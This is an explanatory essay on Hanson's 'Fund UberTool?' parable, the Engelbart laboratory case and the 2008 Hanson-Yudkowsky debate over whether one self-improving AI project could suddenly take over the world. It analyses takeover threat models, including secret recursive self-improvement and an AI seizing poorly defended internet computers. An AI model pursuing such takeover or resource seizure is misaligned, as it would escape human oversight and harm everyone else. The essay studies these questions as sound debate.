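# Robin Hanson's "Fund UberTool?" and the argument against a sudden AI takeover by one small team

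## The imagined company and the growth theory behind it

"Fund UberTool?" is a short essay that the economist Robin Hanson posted on the blog Overcoming Bias on 12 November 2008. Hanson imagines a company that plans to improve its own tools in private until it can dominate most of the world's industries, and asks what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. The essay opened an argument about AI, though it never mentions the subject. Some people believed that a machine able to improve itself might do what UberTool hoped to do, and Hanson wanted to know why anyone who would refuse to fund UberTool should find that plausible.

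Hanson was an associate professor at George Mason University who had earlier spent nine years as a computer researcher. His main opponent was Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They were the chief contributors to Overcoming Bias, then a group blog about systematic errors in human thinking. Their exchange ran through the last weeks of 2008, and the institute later collected it in an e-book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

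"Foom" was the debaters' word for a very fast rise of an AI from modest ability to overwhelming ability. This rise would supposedly come from recursive self-improvement, in which a system uses its gains in ability to make further gains, as when a program that has become better at programming rewrites itself again. Hanson's doubts were mostly about where such growth would happen. In a local takeoff, one team, company or machine grows suddenly and leaves the rest of the world behind. In a global takeoff, the whole economy speeds up together. Hanson's June 2008 post *Outside View of Singularity* describes the local version as a worry that "an AI in some basement" might grow within weeks until it could take over the world. Six days after the UberTool essay, Hanson put the chance of a similar event at less than 1% and guessed that Yudkowsky's figure was over 10%. In that event, a single hand-coded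 AI would go without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful.

### Small innovations and a few enormous ones

The essay relies on a theory of economic growth that Hanson had summarised on 15 June 2008 in a post called "In Innovation, Meta is Max". The first half of the theory is that most of the value of innovation comes from an immense number of small improvements, and that even a large invention such as the computer needs scores of supporting ones before it is worth much. Hanson (2006) had already argued in *The Myth Of Creativity*, a magazine column, that one visionary fewer would matter little, because big inventions like the steam engine are rare and several people tend to arrive at them independently.

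Hanson gave the reasoning behind this in *Economics Of The Singularity*, an essay he wrote for IEEE Spectrum the same June. A tractor has thousands of parts, so a spectacular gain in one part improves the tractor only slightly, and further gains of the same size in that part improve it less and less. Most small gains come from people who build and use a thing, and few come from research laboratories, so a thing tends to improve the more people use it. A large system averages over many parts, so it improves more smoothly than any one of them. The world economy is the largest system and should improve most smoothly. Hanson found that world output from 1950 to 2003 fitted this picture, with no short-term acceleration that anyone could trace to a particular technology.

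In the second half of the June post, Hanson counts perhaps four exceptions, innovations that did change overall growth: animal brains, human brains, farming and industry. He calls them meta-innovations because they raised the rate at which other innovations accumulate. They brought little immediate improvement. The first farmers were not much better at getting food than their hunting ancestors; they were "mainly just better at getting better faster". Yet each of the four raised the rate of accumulation by a factor of sixty or more, in less time than the old economy took to double.

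Hanson sees the periods between these jumps as growth modes, long stretches of roughly steady exponential growth. The figures below combine the magazine essay with a technical paper, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998).

| Growth mode | Began (years ago) | What doubled | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 550 million | Largest brain size | 34 million years | – |
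| Hunting and gathering | 2 million | Human population | 250,000 years | about 140-fold |
| Farming | 10,000 | Farming population | 900 years | about 250-fold |
| Industry | 200 | World output | 15 years | about 60-fold |

Hanson took the possibility of explosive growth seriously. In the magazine essay, he estimates that if another jump like those in the last column came, the world economy would double every week to month. (Dividing 15 years by 60 and by 250 instead gives three months and three weeks. The essay's shorter figures fit the technical paper's preferred model, in which the economy doubles about every six years once the industrial mode has fully taken over.) Hanson thought machine intelligence was the most likely cause of such a jump, and he expected the whole economy to take part in it.

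The evidence for separate growth modes is inconclusive. The human part of the series has 54 data points, and everything before 10,000 BC rests on two population estimates. The first row of the table measures brains, and Hanson grants that brain size is not directly comparable with economic output. A sum of four exponential curves fits the human series with an average error of 1.8%, against 10% for a single hyperbola, a curve that accelerates continuously and reaches infinity at a fixed date. But four exponentials would be expected to fit better because they have more adjustable numbers. *A note on historical economic growth*, on the website Cold Takes, leaves open whether a new mode or continuous acceleration produced modern growth, which is plainly much faster than what came before. This matters for UberTool because if growth has been accelerating all along, there are no rare and separate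 jumps to count.

In the June post, Hanson pointed out that the series covers only innovations that improved the world as a whole. It leaves out what he calls predatory innovations, which mainly let one group gain at the expense of others, so it cannot rule out a very large one. A company that aims to burst into everyone else's markets might be partly predatory in this sense.

### From tools that improve tools to a company that takes over

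The parable starts from ordinary business. Some companies make tools, some redesign and invent them, and all of them use tools in the process. In Hanson's vocabulary, tool type A "aids" tool type B if people use tools of type A when improving tools of type B. Draw an arrow for every such relation in the economy and you have the aiding graph. In places the arrows lead back to where they began, and these loops are the aiding cycles. Computing has one:

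```
  design programs  ------>  chip-making machines
         ^                           |
         |                           v
         +-------  computers  <------+
```

Engineers use design programs to improve chip-making machines, use those machines to make better computers, and use the computers to write better design programs. Kaj Sotala, who summarised the debate for the e-book, mentions a simpler version in which hardware engineers use better computers to design even better ones.

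Hanson writes that tools improve together especially fast when the cycles are short and the aiding relations strong. The essay has no numbers, but an invented example shows why. Suppose three tools form a cycle and each passes on 80% of its gain to the next, so that a 10% improvement in one makes the next 8% better. The first tool gets back a further gain of about 5% after one lap and 2.6% after the second, and its total gain levels off at a little over 20%. In a cycle of six tools with the same 80% rate, the first return is only 2.6% and the total about 14%. If each tool in the three-tool cycle instead passes on 110%, the original 10% comes back as 13%, then as 18%, and the gains keep growing. Short cycles also save time, because somebody has to finish the work on each tool before work on the next can begin.

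Hanson calls a run of unusually favourable mutual improvement a storm. Storms usually run out quickly because the 110% in the invented example does not stay at 110%. According to *Intro to Innovation*, another of Hanson's posts, early innovations make later ones easier, but people also take the easiest and most valuable innovations first. Growth rates commonly rise and then fall, so the second effect usually outweighs the first in the end. The paper on growth modes adds that a process growing much faster than the economy around it almost always slows down as it comes up against the size of that economy. Very rarely, the fast process remakes the economy instead, and total growth speeds up to match it.

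According to "Fund UberTool?", this has happened no more than three times "in all of human history". The June post counted four meta-innovations, seemingly only because it included animal brains, which appeared more than 500 million years before humans. The other three are human brains, farming and industry. Hanson was never firm about the number. In the magazine essay, he wrote that the next jump would be "at least the third one, and perhaps the fifth". The lower count includes only farming and industry, for which the evidence is best.

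The step from meta-innovations to storms is a weaker part of the argument. The UberTool essay cites the June post for the claim that storms caused the jumps, but nothing in that post shows that a tight cycle of tools caused any of them. Hanson's account later shifted, and *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?* (2022) attributes all four jumps to better ways to spread innovations rather than better ways to create them.

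Hanson places the company in this history. He asks the reader to imagine being a venture capitalist who receives a business plan from UberTool Corp. The company has identified a set of tools that help improve one another, and it wants to spend millions pushing them through a storm of mutual improvement. It may sell a few minor patents along the way, but it will keep its main improvements to itself and use them to make its own tool developers more productive. It plans to keep improving in secret, without stopping to cash in on its first success, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries, at which point it will "basically 'take over the world'".

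Hanson concedes that with so large a prize, even a very tiny probability of success might justify the investment, so an investor who says only that the project will almost certainly fail has not yet given a reason to refuse. World output at the time was about $50 trillion a year. If success were worth one year of it, a $10 million stake would break even at odds of one in five million. If success were worth only a hundredth of that, the stake would still break even at one in 50,000. The investor has to say whether anything in the proposal raises the chance even to one in five million, which is what Hanson asks: "just what exactly would it take to convince you"? The historical record does not settle the question, because it contains at most three successes and nobody has counted the promising sets of tools that came to nothing, so there is no success rate to use in the calculation.

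### What readers wanted to see

Several readers answered as investors would. One called the deal unfundable by the standards of both early backers and venture capital firms. An early backer would want a working prototype, the opinion of outside experts, and founders who had put at least 20% of their own wealth into the project. A venture capital firm would want a named first industry, an account of the competition, and a date for getting its money out at a profit. UberTool had none of these, only a plan to become the cheapest producer at some unspecified time. Another reader compared the offer to television advertisements for ways to make a fortune at home, and asked why anyone with such a good opportunity would recruit strangers to share it.

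These rules make sense for ordinary companies, but they do not fully answer Hanson's question. Investors use them to screen out bad bets with ordinary payoffs, and Hanson had stipulated an extraordinary one. The more damaging replies disputed the probability of that payoff.

One reader objected that bursts of tool improvement, especially the big ones, have always depended on the outside world for money and feedback: "There's no such thing as progress in a vacuum." A credible plan would therefore need a series of intermediate products that outsiders could use. This objection fits Hanson's theory closely. If most improvements come from the people who build and use a thing, a company that keeps its best tools to itself cuts itself off from most of the people who would improve them. UberTool's own developers do use its tools, so a defender of the plan has to argue that this one team can find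 the small corrections that elsewhere come from a whole industry and its customers.

Another reader granted that some set of world-changing tools probably exists, but asked how UberTool could know it had found one. The reader supposed that out of trillions of possible paths, millions might work, while billions could be made to sound amazing. A persuasive pitch is then almost no evidence that a set of tools would work. The company would have to show that it had first developed a method for finding tools that aid one another, and explain why that method could tell good sets from bad. Otherwise it might have stumbled on a candidate it liked. This reply addresses the expected-value calculation more directly than any of the others, because the same calculation would favor funding every one of those billions of pitches.

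The same reader argued that once UberTool was more powerful than all the governments, nobody could enforce shareholders' rights. The investor's return would depend on whether the company chose to honour its debts, so the investor would need some guarantee that it would be friendly, at least to its backers. Without that guarantee, the investor could not count on any of the $50 trillion, however good the tools were.

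Yudkowsky also replied, in a comment preserved in the e-book, that a convincing UberTool would have to do something on the order of the inventions on Hanson's list, though he thought farming set too low a standard. He asked why the tool's effect should not be at least as large as farming's if an investor could honestly say that the plan looked like a much larger innovation, which leaves some margin for error. He allowed that venture capitalists tend to exaggerate, and said he would be suspicious of a company that talked about discounted cash flows and return on investment, because people who really believed in such a tool would not behave that way.

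The problem with this answer is that the size of a meta-innovation is hard to see at the start. Hanson says the first farmers and the first industrialists were barely better at their work than their parents. An investor inspecting an early farm would have seen a modest way of getting food, and could have recognised its importance only by understanding why farming would let later improvements accumulate faster. Yudkowsky believed such understanding was possible for AI. Hanson preferred to look at what had happened to similar projects, and one reader had already suggested that historical cases would be the strongest way to show even a small possibility of something so big. The next day Hanson offered one, Douglas Engelbart's computing laboratory.

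## Douglas Engelbart's laboratory as the test case

Douglas Engelbart was an electrical engineer who invented the computer mouse and led a research laboratory in California in the 1960s and 1970s. In "Engelbart As UberTool?" (13 November 2008), Hanson named him as the person who had come closest to carrying out UberTool's plan. Yudkowsky later recalled that his first reaction was "What on Earth? With a mouse?" The comparison made more sense to him after he read the beginning of the research plan that had led to the mouse.

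### A team that improves its own tools

*Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962), a report to the US Air Force, proposed using computers to help people understand and solve complex problems. It treats a person at work as one part of a system that also includes physical tools, language, working methods and training. An improvement in any of these should lead to improvements in the rest. Engelbart saw no reason why people could not improve their intellectual effectiveness as much as they had improved personal travel since the days of horses and sailboats.

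Engelbart's strategy was to go for the quickest gains first and use them to reach the next ones. He therefore wanted to start with computer programmers, because his project would need a great deal of programming and better tools for programmers would speed it up. He recommended "turning loose a group of four to six people" whose assignment was to develop whatever made them better at their assignment. They should build quickly and roughly, and if the approach was working, the gains would be obvious within a year or so without elaborate measurement. In a passage reproduced on the web page *Key Quotes*, the report contrasts this "regenerative interaction" with the "one-pass improvement" that most people expected from computers.

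Engelbart called this way of working bootstrapping, and it is a very short aiding cycle. But his plan for the results was very different from UberTool's. After the first experiments succeeded, one group would keep improving the researchers' own tools while another turned the results into systems for outsiders, with the products "siphoned to the world".

Engelbart had worked at the Stanford Research Institute, a contract research organisation, since 1957. In early 1963 J. C. R. Licklider, who ran the computing office of the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), gave him money to try the plan. In a memoir printed after *Doug Engelbart Introduction by Charles Irby*, Engelbart recalled that the first year was very unproductive. Licklider had asked the team to work over a data link to a computer in Santa Monica. The minicomputer at the laboratory's end cost well over $100,000, had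 a memory of about 8,000 twelve-bit words, and loaded its programs from paper tape. An unexpected offer of money from NASA saved the project.

By 1968 the team had built NLS, the "oN-Line System", which its members used to write, plan and program. The team did bootstrap, using its own tools to build new ones. Barnes (1997), in *Douglas Carl Engelbart*, describes Tree Meta, a program that generated compilers, which translate programmers' code into instructions a machine can run. The team used Tree Meta to make its other compilers and to move NLS from one make of computer to the next.

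Engelbart and 16 colleagues showed the system at a computer conference in San Francisco on 9 December 1968. They spent most of their grant on the demonstration, which needed a 20-foot screen and two microwave links to the laboratory 30 miles away. Engelbart edited text with a mouse, followed links between documents, and talked by video with a colleague who could see the same document. Irby was in the audience and went to the laboratory the next week to ask for a job. According to Barnes, the commercial computer industry thought the approach impractical.

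### The decline

Hanson wrote that Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and that the team then dispersed. The best people did begin to leave that early. Bardini and Friedewald (2002), in *Chronicle of the Death of a Laboratory*, report that several veterans, including Bill English and Jeff Rulifson, went to Xerox's new Palo Alto Research Center in 1970 and 1971. The money lasted longer than Hanson suggests. Bardini and Friedewald date the end of ARPA's funding to 1974. Engelbart remembered significant support until 1977, but said that from 1974 it went increasingly to goals set by others and that his own line of research virtually stopped. The institute sold the system to Tymshare, a computer services company, in 1977. (Barnes gives 1978 for the transfer of the commercial rights.)

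The staff numbers are also uncertain. Bardini and Friedewald count about 30 people by 1969, while Engelbart thought there were about 18 that year and about 45 by 1976. Barnes puts the peak at about 35, and the Computer History Museum puts it at 50. By any of these figures the laboratory was small, and by Engelbart's it was still growing after its leading designers had left.

Barnes attributes the departures partly to bootstrapping itself. The system changed every six to eight months, and each time the team had to learn new methods and roles. Team members were building the tools and were also the experimental subjects. The simple picture of an aiding cycle leaves out the working time lost to learning each better tool.

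Bardini and Friedewald put more weight on the laboratory's relations with outsiders. In 1967 Engelbart volunteered to run the information centre for ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, without consulting his staff. He hoped the network's researchers would use NLS, but most wanted only a library. They also had simpler email programs, so NLS's mail system never spread beyond the laboratory. In January 1972 a staff member wrote that people at an earlier network meeting had considered the project "somewhat of a joke".

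Engelbart responded to the tension with a social experiment. From January 1972 he divided the staff into four groups that had to meet for at least two hours a week. The groups complained about unclear goals and about his leadership. Some members turned to Erhard Seminars Training, a commercial self-help programme with harsh methods, and Engelbart offered to pay half the fee. Bardini and Friedewald see this as the beginning of the collapse. Their account of the seminars relies heavily on a lightly fictionalised memoir by a former insider. Bernstein (2024), in a review of *Bootstrapping*, Bardini's book on the laboratory, finds the use of this source "discomforting" but notes that the group's extensive electronic records support it.

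Engelbart's own explanation was that he, his staff, his sponsors and his users had all expected different things. He eventually decided he could not blame the market for refusing something it was not ready for.

### Hanson's inference

Hanson argues that Engelbart had nearly every advantage UberTool could have. Computers were the most powerful invention of the century, and soon after they appeared, Engelbart saw that they could produce tools that improved one another unusually fast. He knew in some detail what those tools would look like, and he led a skilled team that worked on them for years. Hanson called this "a perfect storm for a tool-takeoff scenario" and asked what odds would have been reasonable for the team taking over the world. He credited Engelbart with never having suggested that it might.

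Hanson answered two days later in *Friendly Teams* that Engelbart's team had not come remotely close to displacing anyone. Its tools did not even seem to make it radically productive at improving its tools, the one task where an aiding cycle should have helped most. Hanson did not think Engelbart had missed some key insight, and doubted that traveling forward in time to see modern software would have helped him much. Most tools need "thousands of small insights" and a few large ones, and these usually come from a large community of builders and users.

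The laboratory's records give this explanation some support. In 1973 Richard Watson, one of its managers, wrote that the system was "not finished through to the level of detail necessary" for much of the information centre's work. Staff had complained the year before about makeshift designs that nobody went back to improve. Engelbart had recommended rough scaffolding in 1962, and this approach quickly got the team to a spectacular demonstration, but the team did not make the kind of small corrections Hanson had in mind.

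Hanson's claim about productivity is only an impression, however, since he gives no measurement of the team's output with and without its tools. Barnes takes nearly the opposite view, crediting Engelbart with having "more or less invented half the concepts of modern computing" by the time the money stopped. That sounds radically productive for a few dozen people, but their talent may explain it better than their tools do. Donald Wallace, a former member, thought the laboratory had employed the best people in the industry.

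Hanson also wrote that small teams had sometimes gained great power suddenly, but that he could not recall a case in which rapidly improving tools were the reason. A reader quoted in *A Few Background Posts by Robin Hanson* answered that the atomic bombs dropped on Japan in August 1945 were an ubertool. The atomic bomb is a good example of sudden power, but nobody used atomic bombs to make better ones, so it is not the kind of case Hanson described.

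### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered on 26 November in "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive", which is in his e-book with Hanson. He agreed that Engelbart would have failed as an UberTool. He argued that each improvement did too little to help produce further improvements.

He measured this with a number, k, borrowed from nuclear physics. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that may split other atoms, and k is the average number of further splits that each split causes. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies out if k is below 1. For tools, k is the size of the next improvement relative to the one that caused it.

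An optimizing compiler can produce a large gain with almost no k. It makes the programs it translates run faster, and since it is a program too, its makers can run it on its own source code. The compiler might then run 50% faster, but it would still make exactly the same changes to code, so a second run would add nothing.

Hanson had pressed Yudkowsky on this in a comment preserved with *Recursion Magic*, asking whether he really thought that modern office workers were only 10% more productive than workers with 1950 tools, "Even at the task of creating better computer tools?" Yudkowsky replied that we could learn little about the chance of a foom even from a 50% gain in office productivity. Only the part of the gain that helps people make the next tool counts towards k.

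Hanson thought computer tools helped with only a small part of mental work because most of that work is hidden. We notice the words we type, but not the brain processes that produce a good sentence or a new idea. Engelbart was right that cutting and pasting beats retyping a page. But if he overestimated tenfold how much of the work of writing is mechanical work at the typewriter, a gain he expected to be 20% would turn out to be 2%. This applies even more to inventing new software, if people do the hard part away from the computer and use it only to type up the result.

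Yudkowsky admitted that he was reading between the lines of a single paper. The passage about "regenerative interaction" suggests that Engelbart understood the difference between a single gain and a cascade. If Yudkowsky is right, Engelbart misjudged how much each gain would contribute to the next. The tenfold figure is invented, and Licklider would have disputed it. According to a history that Barnes quotes, Licklider believed that researchers spent only about 15% of their time thinking and the rest on chores such as looking up facts and plotting graphs. On that estimate, a machine that did all the chores instantly would make a researcher nearly seven times as productive, but the gain could come only once because the thinking would still take just as long.

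The other half of Yudkowsky's reply is that a company in Engelbart's position gets most of its technology from other people. If it produces only 1% of the progress it uses, a 50% improvement in its own research speeds up its total progress by 0.5%. Yudkowsky compared this to a lump of uranium in which only 1% of the atoms can take part in the chain reaction. Companies keep trade secrets, but these add a small private advantage to progress that everyone else gets too.

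Engelbart's tools also could not produce more people like Engelbart. Yudkowsky mentioned the shutdown menu in Windows Vista, which took 43 people at Microsoft more than a year and amounted to an unimpressive few hundred lines of code. He argued that no software yet written could turn its average user into a great designer.

Yudkowsky added that the economy is surprisingly bad at seizing obvious advantages. The investor Warren Buffett had earned higher returns than the economy as a whole for decades, and investors could have given his company, Berkshire Hathaway, hundreds of billions of dollars once its record was long enough to rule out luck. Instead, the company grew mostly by reinvesting its own gains. People have far less reason to notice a research team with a 0.5% edge. Yudkowsky concluded that a team with no realistic hope of beating the world "may as well join it" and sell its product.

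### What k does to a small team

Yudkowsky imagined an outside world with a thousand times as many brains as the company. As an illustration, take a team of 100 facing a world of 100,000, and use his figures for the gains. The first improvement makes the team 50% more productive, which leads to a further gain of 10% and then one of 1%:

1.5 × 1.1 × 1.01 ≈ 1.67

The team now does the work of 167 people. It would need to become a thousand times as productive to match the world, but the cascade is practically over. In this example, k is 0.2 at the first step and 0.1 at the second.

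The next table starts with the same 50% gain but holds k constant, so with a k of 0.5 the gains are 50%, 25%, 12.5% and so on. It assumes the outside world does not change.

| k | What happens to the team of 100 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Levels off at the work of about 240 people |
| 0.9 | Levels off at the work of about 8,700 people |
| 1.0 | Passes the work of 100,000 people in the 18th round |
| 1.1 | Passes the work of 100,000 people in the 12th round |

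If k is 0.9, the team becomes extraordinary but still doesn't overtake the rest of the world. If k is 1.0 or above, the arithmetic sets no limit on the team's growth, and starting small only delays the result. A real team would also need the rounds to be short. If each took two years, twelve would take 24 years, giving outsiders plenty of time to copy the tools or hire away the staff. And k would have to stay high as the easy improvements ran out, which is rare according to Hanson's theory of innovation.

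### How good a test it is

A single failure like Engelbart's is weak evidence against a small chance of success. An investor who had given him one chance in 50,000 of taking over the world would have expected him to fail, and would have little reason to change the odds for the next such team. The case does count against the view that early insight, skilled people and tools that improve one another are enough to make success likely.

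The laboratory is also an imperfect test because Engelbart never tried the secret part of UberTool's plan. He published his ideas, ran a public service on the network and wanted his tools to spread. Yudkowsky had suggested earlier in the debate that Engelbart could share the mouse with fellow scientists because they wanted much the same things and nobody was racing for a single prize. The laboratory also had quarrels and sponsors with other priorities, either of which might have ruined it even if its tools had been much better. One reader of Hanson's post listed marketing, luck, timing, charisma and managerial ability among the things a takeover would have required, and thought it would be quite a coincidence if one small group had them all.

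Some readers denied that the plan had failed. One wrote that Engelbart "PRETTY MUCH DID" produce the UberTool, though not alone, because the internet, Google and the rest of modern computing are exactly the tools for thinking that he had described. Engineers could not design the next processor, with its two billion transistors, without using the current ones. On this view the aiding cycle worked, but it ran through an entire industry and nobody owned it, which is close to what Hanson would predict. Yudkowsky accepted that humanity is growing explosively compared with the rest of the biosphere, but wanted to keep the word "foom" for things that are very fast relative to the observer. We cannot infer from a civilisation's fast growth whether one project could outpace it.

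Hanson and Yudkowsky thus agreed about what would have happened to Engelbart, and their explanations overlap a good deal, since a company that makes 1% of the progress it uses depends on a large community. They disagreed about whether this dependence is unavoidable. Hanson thought useful tools in general need many contributors. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart needed them because people still had to do the thinking, and that it would be "a different story" if the tool were itself a mind and could take over more and more of the outsiders' work. Engelbart's laboratory cannot settle this disagreement, because he built tools to help human thinkers and never tried to replace them.

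## How the parable was used in the 2008 debate on sudden AI takeoff

Hanson's post about the failure of Engelbart's team ends by turning to AI. Some people feared that a few AI minds working together, or just one, might improve themselves so quickly that they could take over the world. At the end of *Friendly Teams* Hanson asks "what makes that scenario reasonable if the UberTool scenario is not?" He never set out the argument behind this question formally, but it seems to run like this:

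1. It is not reasonable to give UberTool more than a minute chance of taking over the world.
2. An AI project that hopes to take over the world by improving itself has the same plan as UberTool. It would start as a small part of the economy, work in private, and use each improvement to make the next.
3. Two plans that are alike in every respect that bears on success deserve about the same odds.
4. So unless someone can name a relevant difference, the AI project's chance is minute too.

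Anyone who expects a local takeoff therefore has to either defend UberTool or explain how AI differs in a way that makes it easier for one project to outrun everyone else. A reason to think that AI will speed up the whole economy is not enough, because Hanson expected that anyway.

Yudkowsky first replied by asking what distinguished Engelbart from the two earlier occasions when something really had taken over the world. He meant the first molecule that could copy itself, which he described four days later, and evidently the human brain, rather than farming or industry. Hanson accepted nearly all of this history. Both men therefore believed that a tiny part of the world can displace the rest, and the question became whether an AI project would be more like the first humans or Engelbart's laboratory.

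### What lets one competitor pull ahead

Hanson approached this as an economist in "Friendliness Factors" (16 November), which is in his e-book with Yudkowsky. He imagined several firms competing to make the next lawnmower or mobile phone and asked what determines how far ahead the best one finishes.

The gap between the leading firm and its rivals tends to be wide if the design is lumpy, meaning that quality depends more on a few crucial choices than on many small ones. It also widens if winning one round helps a firm win the next, or if the first firm to reach a valuable resource can easily seize and defend it. Leaks of information narrow the gap because rivals can copy the best design, and shared standards make the leaked information easier to use. Firms that buy parts from each other also stay closer together, since some of the winner's gains go to its suppliers.

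Hanson thought these conditions had changed over time. Our form of life seems to have wiped out every trace of any other, but farming and industry produced much less unequal results. He attributed this mainly to information leaking more easily and thought it boded well for the future.

Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list and suggested more. He noted, for example, that many people can use a good design at once, but an AI that had seized the poorly defended computers on the internet might be able to keep other AIs off them. Of his additions, he cared most about "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work or changes its own structure. He thought recursivity and cumulative advantage together explained why human brains had taken over and Engelbart had not.

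Hanson added many of the suggestions to his list but was not sure he understood this one. He did not see why AIs should have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools. UberTool's output also becomes its input, so recursion sets an AI apart in a relevant way only if its loop is much stronger or of a different kind.

In "Setting the Stage", posted two days later, Hanson put the chance of a single hand-coded AI suddenly becoming overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and guessed that Yudkowsky would put it at more than 10%. In the reply printed in the e-book, Yudkowsky credits the idea of an intelligence explosion to the mathematician I. J. Good but does not comment on the figure. They agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and that some people should already be working on making it friendly, but disagreed modestly about which kind would come first.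 Hanson expected emulations, computer copies of particular human brains, in about two to six decades, and thought hand-coded AI would take longer.

Hanson's 1% is only an upper limit, so it doesn't show whether he thought AI was as hopeless as UberTool or many times more promising. A 1% chance would be far too generous for UberTool, since at those odds an investor would value a shot at a $50 trillion prize at $500 billion.

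### An optimizer that can rewrite itself

Yudkowsky had sketched his proposed difference in June, months before the parable, in "Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion". He uses "optimization process" to mean anything that can find rare good designs among a vast number of bad ones. Shuffling the parts of a car at random almost certainly produces something that cannot move. Engineers can find the rare arrangement that can, and natural selection finds similarly rare arrangements that survive and reproduce.

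He then distinguishes an optimizer from what it produces. Natural selection produced cats, which are far more complicated than natural selection, but cats did not change how selection works. A few products did change it, such as sex, which lets selection recombine the genes of two parents. Such changes were rare enough that biologists use them to divide the history of life into periods. Science is similar. Progress has accelerated as each discovery makes others easier, even though the human brain has changed little and still has the same main parts as the brains of the first farmers.

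An AI that understood its own design could rewrite the part that does the designing, and the improved version could do the next rewrite. If the AI is strong enough, its growth explodes. Yudkowsky compares asking a weaker AI to improve itself to telling a chimpanzee to rewrite its own brain. Growth would be gradual only if diminishing returns almost exactly cancelled the feedback. He later pointed out that a 2 GHz processor performs about 10^15 sequential steps in a week and about 10^19 in a century. Everything humans would call fast or slow falls within those four powers of ten, and he saw no reason why an AI's growth should fall there too.

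An AI project might be limited by human speeds, because it starts with human programmers and hardware from human factories, and it may have to wait for physical experiments.

Yudkowsky cited evolution as evidence that returns would not fall sharply. The human brain is about four times as large as a chimpanzee's and seems to have much the same architecture, and evolving it did not take a thousand times as much natural selection. He took this to mean that the design of minds had not reached steeply diminishing returns by the human level. Hanson thought a factor of four was far too small to show this. Yudkowsky also expected an AI to have ways to grow that evolution lacked. A successful AI might spread onto 5,000 times as much hardware in five minutes, whereas our ancestors' brains took about five million years to grow fivefold.

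In "Permitted Possibilities and Locality" (3 December), Yudkowsky turned to why the growth should stay in one place. He noted that AI programs of the time almost never exchanged what they had learned. A programmer might buy a database of chess games for a new program but would not buy another program's finished understanding of chess. Different designs store knowledge in incompatible ways, and a change to one program's code is usually useless in another's. An AI would therefore find it much easier to improve itself than to sell the improvement.

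This is his most direct answer to the question about UberTool. If he was right, information leaks and shared standards would do much less to keep AI projects at a similar level than they do for mobile phone makers. But he was generalising from the state of AI in 2008. He recognised that this might change, though he thought it was up to Hanson to argue that it would.

### The chip makers who run on their own chips

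By December, Hanson and Yudkowsky still hadn't agreed on what "recursion" meant, and on the 5th Yudkowsky tried to explain it with an example in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008). A man earns $100,000 a year, spends all of it, and then buys a single $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year. His income rises to $100,500 and stays there. Another investor has $100,000 in bonds at 5% interest and reinvests 80% of the interest, so the investment grows by 4% a year and each gain adds to the next. One way to tell the cases apart is to imagine a $10,000 windfall. The first man would spend it, with no lasting effect on his earnings, but someone who habitually reinvests half of any windfall would earn more from then on.

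Some readers had argued that the chip industry was already recursive, because engineers use computers to design computers. Applying the same test, Yudkowsky guessed that if Intel's engineers had only ten-year-old computers, the next doubling of computing power might take 19 months instead of 18, and that with computers from ten years in the future it might take 17. One reader objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on 1998 hardware. Yudkowsky replied that Intel would link many old machines together and would hardly notice the cost, though neither he nor the reader had figures from Intel.

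He then supposed that the engineers were themselves software, running on the newest chips they had made. The first doubling takes 18 months. The engineers now think twice as fast, so they get through the next 18 months of work in nine months of calendar time, and the 18 months after that in four and a half:

18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + … = 36 months

On paper they fit infinitely many doublings into three years. Yudkowsky writes this as a differential equation, in which *t* is calendar time and *y* is the amount of time the engineers have experienced. In suitable units the speed of the chips is e^y, and the engineers' time passes at the speed of the chips:

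dy/dt = e^y, which gives y = −ln(C − t)

Here C is a fixed date, and *y* goes to infinity as *t* approaches it. In the sum above, the engineers speed up only once per doubling. If they speed up continuously, the date arrives after about 26 months. Physical limits would stop the process before then. Setbacks would also look shorter from outside. If the engineers were running at 64 times human speed and got stuck for what was ten years to them, less than two months would pass for the rest of us.

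Yudkowsky said the parable was not a realistic forecast. He thought it missed the most interesting part, because the engineers become faster without becoming smarter. Another problem for UberTool is that the parable puts everyone on the chips, including customers and investors, and assumes that robots speed up at the same rate. It shows how a whole economy might accelerate, which is a global takeoff. A single company would have to supply the faster customers, investors and robots itself or learn to do without them.

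Hanson objected in the comments that if Yudkowsky's "recursive" meant accelerating growth, nobody yet knew whether AI research would be recursive, and if it meant a loop of factors that encourage one another, many such loops do not accelerate. He also found the model extremely stark because it left out things that even the simplest growth theories include. Yudkowsky answered that he meant neither, and that recursion means taking a process whose output depends on time and making its speed depend on its own output. He conceded that the result can be slower than the original process if returns are poor, and that it can get stuck for a billion years. This clarifies his term but leaves open how good an AI's returns would be.

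### Trade, hockey sticks and heavy bumpers

Hanson had long doubted self-sufficiency. In "Dreams of Autarky" (27 November), he reprinted parts of a 1999 essay about futurists who underestimate how much people depend on one another. They imagine space colonies that make nearly everything they need, though colonies in Antarctica or under the sea would be easier and hardly anyone wants to build them. A local takeoff requires two similar assumptions: that progress in some field depends only on advances a small group can keep producing at will, and that progress in that field alone is enough to take over the world. Hanson granted that small isolated groups were becoming more capable, but noted that small groups trading with everyone else were also improving and were far ahead.

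Yudkowsky also expected automation to increase gradually, but he pointed out that a typical computer does most of its own work. Sending information costs almost nothing, yet people rarely send hard calculations to distant specialised processors. Hanson said that highly automated production need not be local, because different groups could automate different steps and ship the results to each other.

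A week later, in "Beware Hockey-Stick Plans", Hanson returned to the investor's point of view. The title refers to the sales forecasts of internet start-ups, which stayed flat and then shot upwards. He imagined a company that examines many models of demand for its product. In nearly all of them, demand grows either so slowly that the company loses most of a $1 million investment, or so fast that it makes billions. The company argues that even a 0.1% chance of the fast case makes it a good investment.

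Hanson had conceded in the original parable that a tiny chance might be enough to justify investing. Here he objects to estimating that chance from the share of imagined models that show explosive growth. Even if half of them do, very few million-dollar investments have ever returned billions. He also did not think feedback loops were special. For example, cheaper transport lets firms serve larger markets, which allows more specialisation, including in transport.

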